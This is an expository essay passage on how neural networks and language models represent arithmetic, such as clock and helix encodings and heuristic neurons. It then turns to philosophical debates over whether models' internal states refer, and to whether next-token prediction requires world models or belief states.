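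*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are different algorithms and treats both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how remainders can identify a number: 8, for example, is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each frequency similarly favours a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer does well at every frequency. Whether two networks use the same method then depends on how detailed the description is, because the two formulas have the same angles but differ in how the network combines them.

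A description can also make a simple method look complicated. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found them using all frequencies, with no sign of a compact rule. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analyses' use of a mathematical tool designed for addition. The corresponding tool for multiplication showed that a one-layer transformer trained modulo 113 used few frequencies and converted multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹ = 2, which is correct because 12 is 2 modulo 5.

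### Neurons with narrow specialities

A language model isn't trained on a complete set of sums, and it has to use the same parameters for everything else it does. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem. A component mattered if replacing its activations shifted the answer towards that of the other problem. In Llama3-8B, the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic.

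Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular digits or to two identical numbers. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160 and a third those ending in 8. None of them alone can identify the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

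To test this, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, which makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced, and no sudden jump like the one in grokking.

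Using these heuristics together, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while GPT-J got only 23% of additions right. Llama3-8B didn't lack relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer less support in total. A vote among heuristics would be expected to fail this way, but a rule that the model carries out imprecisely could too.

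### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add by following a rule. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that all three represent a number as a position on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, for example, 47 and 87 share a position because both end in 7.

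Adding on the helix works much like the Clock. For 47 + 38, the circle with period 10 turns 7 into 252° and 8 into 288°. These add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, 169.2° and 136.8° add up to 306°, the position of 85. The first circle gives the last digit clearly, while the second gives the whole number but places neighbouring numbers only 3.6° apart. All the circles repeat after 100, so the model would need the straight line to distinguish 25 from 125.

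To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced its activation for the first number with the helix position of another number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 when they copied the full original activation and 3.09 with a polynomial curve with as many terms. They then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention carries the helices of the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and later ones convert it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate how the model gets from the first two helices to the third, which is the step where a rule for addition would have to be.

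Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia, and their accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 would look like a detector of even numbers, and one that reads the circle with period 10 would look like a detector of last digits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about 75% of its performance. So some of the heuristics could be parts of a rule that is hard to recognise one neuron at a time. This probably isn't true of all of them, because the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues list for the four operations include remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, which circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 don't provide.

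The helix also has a limited range. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums up to 99 right, and all three models did worse on the larger ones. In the other study, GPT-J got 23% right on numbers up to 300. This suggests a steep decline, though some of the difference may come from the prompts, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions that improved the results considerably. They also found a sharp break at 100 in the way GPT-J represents numbers. Both studies used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. A model such as Gemma 2, which reads one digit at a time, must use a further procedure to combine the digits.

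### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* presents its 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later commercial model. The researchers mapped which internal features were active on a given prompt and how those features influenced each other and the answer. They tested such maps by suppressing features. On 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum and the other works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95.

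Splitting the calculation this way makes carrying unnecessary. The last digit depends only on the 6 and the 9, so a table of 100 digit pairs would cover every case. If the other path estimates the sum at about 92, the answer is 95, the nearest number that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by nearly 5 in either direction without changing the answer. Each path alone is a heuristic, but together they are reliable as long as the estimate stays within that margin.

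However, the two-path method gets harder to use as the numbers get longer. An error of 5 is about 5% of 95 but only 0.05% of 9,595, so each extra digit requires the estimate to be ten times as precise. Column addition doesn't have this problem. A model could extend the two-path method by working out more digits exactly, but the trace of 36 + 59 can't show whether Claude does so. The maps also capture only part of Claude's computation.

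*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the heuristic neurons as evidence against a coherent algorithm and Anthropic's trace as evidence for a more structured one, and concludes that there is still no unified account. The underlying studies differ in their models, their methods and the size of the numbers, so each conclusion could be right for the model studied. A single model might also use several methods, as the small network did midway through grokking.

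### A mathematician's numbers

A model might add correctly without representing numbers the way mathematicians understand them. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues looked for this kind of understanding in models' internal representations rather than in their answers. They studied operations that combine two elements of a set into a third, such as addition and multiplication. They examined whether the representations captured the geometry of the set, simple properties of the two numbers, and algebraic properties of the operation, such as commutativity (a + b always equals b + a).

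The models stored a good deal of information, including which numbers divide a and b in a problem such as a × b, and some of their representations matched known mathematical structures, such as a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But these representations tended to be local and fragile, which can limit the range of numbers a method works on. GPT-J's representation, for example, breaks between 99 and 100, although mathematically that step is the same as any other.

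## What it takes for an internal state to refer

When Kantamneni and Tegmark moved a number's position on GPT-J's helix, the model's answer changed to match. Their experiment left open whether the position for 47 is about the number or only about the numeral "47". Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. "Coconut" refers to coconuts, and so does a cook's thought that the coconuts have run out. One well-known argument holds that a network trained only on text could never learn this relation.

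### Meaning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. The intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window. Their argument has three premises:

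1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. Training on text supplies form and nothing else.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for anyone to learn how it relates to things outside language.

If all three are true, a network trained only on text can't learn meaning.

To support this, they tell a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at detecting patterns taps the underwater cable. It learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and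 the octopus can't give a useful answer.

The story supports the premise that form doesn't contain enough information. It stipulates that the octopus receives only signals, and the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut is a gap in its grasp of meaning only if meaning involves objects such as coconuts. Bender and Koller make the same point with a network that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Colleagues replied that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to recognise such tests could learn some of Java's meaning from them, but said that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. This concession is awkward because unit tests are text too, so whether text supplies "only form" seems to depend partly on what the learner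 can do with it.

Bender and Koller also predicted that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they asked GPT-2 for help with the bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the octopus. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that the argument about meaning doesn't by itself imply anything about tasks that take place entirely in language. The prediction also assumed that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with what people want to talk about, which a system with general rules wouldn't have to do. The models' later success is therefore evidence against the prediction, but not directly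 against the three premises.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning consists in a relation to something outside language. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. They can work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, though there is no such king. Reference also seems to contribute little to the meaning of some concrete words. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and people who know the word have never considered most of these possibilities. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

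Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, the concept of payment is related to the concept of buying, so when credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps. On this theory, whether a network has such concepts depends on how its internal states relate to each other.

Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the claim that form contains too little information. Like Sutskever, they think a learner may be able to work back from text to what produced it, in this case people's concepts, much as physicists can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite mathematical results showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a one-dimensional record of its behaviour. These results support their view only by analogy,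 since nobody has shown that human thought and writing meet the theorems' conditions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives more direct support by reviewing evidence that researchers can map the vectors of language models onto those of vision models well enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. If the match is close enough, an octopus that came ashore might identify the coconut by working out which object resembles the others in the right ways, but until then it could not apply the word to anything.

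Two things can have the same role, which is a difficulty for role theory. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from "water", but they are talking about different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something other than consistency has to pick out the one that fits our world.

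Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role and agree that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense, the way an expression presents what it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-based model's representations have none unless they acquire it indirectly, but they may have some if sense also counts.

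### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen deny that text is only form. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, and the sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

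Luke has never met Peano, and his one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel instead. When Luke uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to beeches by relying on experts who can tell them apart. The words in training text have histories of this kind. If a model processes the same article about Peano that Luke read and then writes the same sentence he does, its lack of experience with Peano is no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's.

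Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and therefore whether its words refer. One objection is that, to refer, a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. They reply that this intention can't require much reflection, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference, but they accept that a model might lack even that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) agrees with them about externalism but argues that speakers' intentions do play a role in determining reference.

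A word's history also can't distinguish one kind of model from another. An n-gram model that had counted the words in Luke's article would reproduce "Peano" with the same history. Either its output refers too, or membership of the community requires something more, perhaps something about how the model works inside. Even if a model's words refer, its internal states may not, and the model may not have learned what the words mean, which was Bender and Koller's question.

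### A function acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière take theories that philosophers developed for brains and apply them to a model's internal states. They first distinguish five things that people call grounding: a representation's connection to an object in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding shared by two speakers, or to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, connects a representation to something other than more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but thinks the problem of how a model's vectors could have it remains unsolved.

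According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information was useful. For instance, some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, and natural selection preserved them because they did so. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

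Language models can meet the first condition because people who perceive and act in the world wrote their training text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning in their Brains Blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, the model's success depends on how the world is, so training preserves states that carry information about the world. But human raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so if they share a false belief, training may favour states that track the belief instead of the fact. The fine-tuning argument also doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who exempted systems trained on more than predicting text from their claim.

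Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough, and this does conflict with the 2020 argument. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position because they improve its predictions. The claim is easiest to defend when the rules are strict and the moves depend on the position. In ordinary text, the next sentence depends on what the writer believes or wants to claim, which may not be true.

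Surprisingly, their account implies that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a network trained on lifelong recordings of everything millions of people saw, heard and did. It would learn far more about the world than a language model does, but it too would only be predicting the next piece of a recording. A robot body makes a difference if training rewards internal states for helping the robot act successfully, as in some recent models that control robots, but not if another program just carries out the language model's instructions.

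Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller represents something, because they don't claim that grounded states amount to a mind or to understanding. But reference would then be common among machines, and much less impressive than the debate about language models makes it seem.

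### Structural match and exploitation

Another account, which is associated with the philosopher Nicholas Shea and which Williams (2026) applies to language models, starts from structure. Suppose we pair each internal state of a system with a situation in some domain. The structures match if the internal states are related to each other in the same way as the situations. In a domain that changes, such as a board game, whatever takes the system from state u to state v when it reads a move should correspond to the move that turns u's situation into v's.

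Matches of this kind are common. Five pebbles in a row match the order of five stations on a railway line, but they don't represent the railway. The system also has to exploit the match. The relations between its states must guide its behaviour, and the behaviour must work because those relations correspond to relations in the domain. A passenger who moved a finger from pebble to pebble to keep track of the stops would be exploiting the order of the pebbles.

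The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A system can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that if someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use that information.

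A thermometer carries information about temperature, and its column is higher at higher temperatures. But nothing uses this information until someone reads the thermometer or connects it to a heating system. In direct sunlight it might show 40°C when the air is at 25°C. This is an error only because its makers meant it to measure the air, since 40°C may be the temperature of the glass. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Fred Dretske counted a state as carrying the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of that thing is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, so to allow for error, he held that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning.

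A paper map has a richer structure. Its lines join in the same way as the streets, and it becomes wrong if the city closes a bridge. But structure may not be enough to determine what a map refers to. If part of a town in Ohio happened to have the same layout as part of a town in Kent, a map of the Kent streets would match both equally well, and only its history would make it a map of Kent. A Walker uses the map's match with the streets to get around, whereas a network would itself have to use the representation it contains.

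Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it carried fairly specific information. When researchers amplified the direction, the model brought up the bridge even when asked about food at McDonald's. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction in ordinary text, because the amplified values were artificial.

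It is harder to establish whether this direction can misrepresent anything. Suppose it became strongly active for a description of Lisbon's similar red bridge, and Claude then placed that bridge in San Francisco. We could say that the direction misrepresented the Lisbon bridge, or that it stood for red suspension bridges all along and the mistake came later. The activations and the output would be the same either way. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what the direction is for, and so something about why training produced it.

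### Numbers, kinds and other abstractions

All these examples are physical things that can affect an instrument, a surveyor or a writer, but the number 7 can't affect anything. In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf showed why this is a problem for any view that bases knowledge or reference on causal contact. "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" seems to have the same form as "There are at least three large cities older than New York". If "New York" refers to a city, "17" should refer to a number. But if people can know about or refer to something only when they are causally connected to it, they can't know about or refer to numbers. We therefore have to give up either the simple account of what mathematical sentences mean or the requirement of causal contact.

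Kinds raise a milder version of the problem, because people have causal contact with individual coconuts but not with the kind *coconut*. A causal theorist can say that people attached the word to the kind by pointing at samples. But each sample is also a fruit, a seed and a brown object, so contact with it doesn't determine which of these kinds the word names. Something else must determine that, such as the speaker's intention or the word's role in people's reasoning.

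Mathematicians have no causal contact with the number 7, so a critic can't argue that a model fails to refer to 7 merely because it has none either. Whether the model does refer to 7 depends on what makes reference to numbers possible for people. If it is the role of number words in arithmetic, a model's internal states must have that role too, and GPT-J's helix, which breaks between 99 and 100, has it only in part. If it is a community's use of the words, the question is again whether the model belongs to that community. A critic can still object that a model has no causal contact with coconuts, since people can see and touch them.

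The networks that add around a circle match the structure of modular addition and use it, but that structure determines only how the numbers relate to each other, not which is which. In addition modulo 5, for example, doubling every number turns 1 into 2, 2 into 4, 3 into 1 and 4 into 3, and leaves 0 the same. The true sum 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which is also true, and the same holds for all 25 sums. Doubling also leaves the complete table of sums modulo 113 unchanged, so nothing in the table indicates which token stands for 1.

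People can settle what "1" refers to by counting things, such as the noses on a face. A language model that reads only text also has things to count. In the Anthropic research that Alexander cites, Claude tracks the number of characters in a line of text, and those characters are part of its input. So for small whole numbers, at least, a text predictor may have something like the contact with examples that people have, though it has no comparable contact with coconuts.

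### What an experiment would have to show

Bender and Koller's decisive test is whether a system can connect words to things when its training never paired them. For example, researchers could show a text-only model some photographs and ask it to pick out the coconut. But the model needs some way to take in the photographs, and if that involves training on captions, it has learned from more than form. Researchers could also show the model how a few words pair with images and then test it on other words, which would reveal how much of the structure it had already learned from text.

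To apply conceptual role theory, researchers need to test what a model infers. Suppose they tell a model that people in some country pay for everything with shells. If its concept of a postage stamp has the right connections, the model should conclude that people there buy stamps with shells, even if no one has mentioned stamps. Researchers would also check that changing the model's internal state for payment changes what it infers about stamps but not what it infers about unrelated things.

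Internal evidence matters less to the community account, which depends mainly on where the training text came from. The question closest to being testable is whether the model tries to use words as other people do. One might look for a state that represents the accepted use of a word, and check whether the model corrects itself when an expert says that a tree is an elm. A model that had learned to agree with whoever spoke last would also correct itself, so the experiment should include confident remarks from people who can't identify elms.

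Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires evidence about training as well as the finished model. Researchers would have to find a state that carries information about something in the world, and show that training preserved the state because it carries that information. They could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for outputs that match the facts and the other for outputs that match a common misconception, and compare the resulting states.

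To show structural match and exploitation, researchers have to compare the relations between internal states with those in the domain, then change a state and see whether the output changes as the match predicts. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that a network trained on routes through Manhattan meets both conditions. Harding's criterion of misrepresentation adds a test that doesn't require changing a state. In the story about Zuko and Iroh, a model might wrongly answer that Zuko is in the store. If its internal state also placed him in the store, the error would have begun with a misrepresentation of the story. If the state placed him in the kitchen, the model would have represented the story correctly, and the error would have occurred between that state and the answer.

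## World models and the argument that prediction requires them

Suppose a language model reading the story about Zuko and Iroh has an internal state that places Zuko in the kitchen, and uses that state to predict the next word. Some definitions count this state as a small world model. Others also require the model to be able to predict what would happen if Zuko went through the door.

### From lookup table to simulator

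The strictest definition of a world model comes from reinforcement learning, where it is a transition function. This function gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the current state s and an action a, written P(s′ | s, a). For a lift on the ground floor, it might give a probability of 0.99 that pressing "3" leads to the third floor and 0.01 that the lift gets stuck. A system that represents only which floor the lift is on has no world model in this sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues use this definition in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and note that other researchers apply the term to a representation of the current state alone.

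*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, for whom a world model consists of "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of the things, relations and processes in the real world. This definition resembles structural match and exploitation, but also requires the representation to be abstract and efficient to use. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) complains that the term has become ambiguous, but defines it very broadly. The definition covers any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions, which would include almost any useful internal state.

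A reasonable definition of a world model in a next-token predictor is an internal structure that mirrors the states of a domain and how they change, and that the predictor uses. In a weaker sense of the term, a usable record of the current state is enough.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, orders world models by the questions people can use them to answer, rather than giving a single definition. His examples, as Mitchell retells them, are models of the solar system. One is an orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move around the Sun when someone turns a handle.

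| Model | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Which planet is closest to the Sun? (if the answer is in the table) | Anything that isn't in the table |
| Map | Which planet is the largest? | If Mercury and Earth line up at noon today, where will they be at noon tomorrow? |
| Orrery | Where will Mercury and Earth be at noon tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had 5% more mass? |
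| Simulator of gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had 5% more mass? | Would the oceans freeze if the Sun gave off less light? |

A map shows one state, while an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, also reproduces how states change. A simulator computes those changes from their causes, so it can handle a Sun that nobody has observed. But it covers only the causes its makers included, so a simulator of gravity alone contains no light or heat. In 2025, Mitchell compared the geometry of word vectors to a map, and a language model's ability to keep track of who does what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed simulator. She also pointed out that maps, orreries and simulators are tools that need a user. Inside a network, the user would have to be the rest of the network, and how that works is poorly understood.

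### A state as a class of histories

All these definitions assume that one can say what a state is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that makes this easy, which it calls cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. A transcript of the game is a list of column numbers.

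The transcripts "3, 5" and "5, 3" put the players' colours in different places, but they give the columns the same heights. Only the heights affect which later moves are legal, so the same continuations can follow both transcripts, and the two histories belong to the same state. In general, a state is a class of histories with the same possible futures. If chance is involved, those futures must also have the same probabilities.

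This makes a state an abstraction in the sense of the equation f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ turns a transcript into seven column heights and g works out the legal continuations from the heights alone. After ten moves in a grid with at least ten rows, there are 7^10 = 282,475,249 possible transcripts but only 8,008 combinations of heights. No two combinations can be merged without losing information about which continuations are legal, because some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, establishes this for every process with a finite number of states, provided the list of states contains no duplicates.

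What counts as a state depends on what has to be predicted. If the transcript also recorded who got four in a row, the colours would affect what came next, and "3, 5" and "5, 3" would lead to different states.

### The argument and its first premise

Sutskever's claim that a good predictor must represent what produced the text is an informal version of an argument with four premises:

1. Text comes from processes with hidden states, such as the position in a game or a character's plans.
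2. The best possible predictor must carry whatever about those states bears on the text to come.
3. Training brings a network close to the best possible predictor.
4. The network stores what it carries in a reusable form, as a compact state that one rule updates whenever a new token arrives.

If all four are true, a well-trained predictor contains a world model in the stronger sense.

The claim that text comes from processes with hidden states is easy to accept. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of such a model, as long as the model may have infinitely many states. For strings of matched brackets, the hidden state could be the number of brackets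 still open, which has no upper limit.

But we can't learn much about the world from a premise that is true of any text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, and we can tell two states apart from the text only if they lead to different continuations. If a suspect's shoe size never affects a word of a detective novel, a model can predict the novel perfectly without representing the shoe size.

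### What the best predictor has to carry

Vafa and colleagues give an exact result for domains that work like a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. In a street map, for example, the junctions are states and the turns are tokens. A token that the domain doesn't allow leads to a reject state, from which nothing can follow.

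"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" counts a model as having recovered an automaton if, after every valid sequence, the model gives a non-zero probability to exactly the continuations the automaton allows. The paper proves that a model does this if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid sequence it gives a non-zero probability to all the allowed next tokens and no others. This holds because a long continuation is valid only if each of its tokens is allowed when it arrives. For example, a model of street routes that is never wrong about which turns are allowed next is also never wrong about which routes are allowed.

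This supports the second premise, but recovery here concerns a model's output, not its internal states. A table listing every valid transcript with its legal next moves would also count as recovery. In the column game with six rows, the table would have to cover about 10^31 complete games, although there are only 7^7 = 823,543 states. No network could hold the table, so a network that predicted exactly would have to compute the column heights or something equivalent. It could keep a running record of the heights or recount the discs at every move.

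A reader of ordinary text usually can't be sure of the hidden state. Shai and colleagues use a small process with three hidden states, A, B and C, to show what the best predictor does in that case. From A the process always emits 0 and moves to B. From B it always emits 1 and moves to C. From C it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to A. The output therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit.

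A reader who starts at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. These probabilities form a belief state, which the reader updates with Bayes' rule after each new token. To do this, the reader multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state would emit the token, assigns the result to the state that follows, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

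Suppose the first token is 1. A can't have emitted it. B contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, which goes to C, and C contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which goes to A. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives C a probability of 2/3 and A a probability of 1/3. If the next token is 0, A contributes 1/3, which goes to B, and C contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which goes to A. After "10", A and B are therefore equally likely. Other sequences work the same way:

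| Tokens so far | A | B | C | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After both "10" and "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that kept only this probability would treat the two histories alike. But if a 1 follows, the next token can be either 0 or 1 after "101" and must be 0 after "011", so the predictor would get one of them wrong unless it could reread the earlier tokens. A loss that grades only the next token can therefore reward a network for keeping information that it won't need until later.

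### Belief states in trained networks

To test whether transformers represent belief states, Shai and colleagues trained one on the output of another process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities that make up a belief state. The map's outputs formed the same fractal, which had become clearer as training went on. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states, so the fitting procedure hadn't created it.

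A further process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction. The researchers could see this only when they combined the activations from all the layers. Much of the information was gone by the final layer, where the network only has to predict the next token.

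Shai and colleagues studied processes with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. For a board game or a language, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could carry only a compressed version. The researchers also didn't test whether the network uses Bayes' rule to update its belief state.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies positions in space rather than abstract states. A walker takes 20 steps on a grid, moving left, right, up or down each time, and must finish at a given point. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next step from up to seven earlier ones. The walker's position and the number of steps it has taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk.

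Suppose the walker has to be back where it began after 20 steps, and after eight steps it is two squares to the right of that point. With 12 steps left, it goes left with probability 49/144 (34%), right with probability 25/144 (17%), and up or down with probability 35/144 (24%) each. Whenever it is at the starting point with steps left, all four probabilities are 1/4, whether it has taken two steps or six. So the probabilities for the next step often depend on less than the full state, which is the walker's position and the number of steps left.

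The transformers nevertheless represented the full state. In the first layer, attention took a plain average of the steps so far. After right, right, up and left, for example, the average step is a quarter of a square to the right and a quarter of a square up. This average discards the order of the steps, but together with a signal for the number of steps, it determines the position. In one version, obstacles made three different positions share the same next-step probabilities, and the network still represented them differently. Networks trained with different endpoints or obstacles had very similar representations at this stage, and only later layers adapted them to the task.

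Recurrent networks, an older design, predicted just as well and also encoded the position, but they mixed it with other information. The researchers conclude that whether a network represents the world as a distinct geometry depends on its architecture, and that optimal prediction doesn't guarantee such a representation. They didn't test their networks on unfamiliar kinds of walk, so the study leaves open how far the representation would generalise.

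### How close training comes to the best predictor

All these small networks predicted almost perfectly. The equivalence that Vafa and colleagues proved requires exact prediction, and they use the column game to show that very good prediction isn't enough. A model could ignore the board and give each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 at every move. It would make a mistake only when some column is full. With 1,000 rows, no column is full in (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3%, of states, so the model would pass a test of legal moves in all of those states while containing no information about the board. With six rows, it would pass in (6/7)^7, or 34%, of states.

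Two states can share almost all of their short continuations. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence of moves that is legal from one but not the other has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal from both. A test of single next moves would miss the difference, so Vafa and colleagues designed tests that compare longer continuations.

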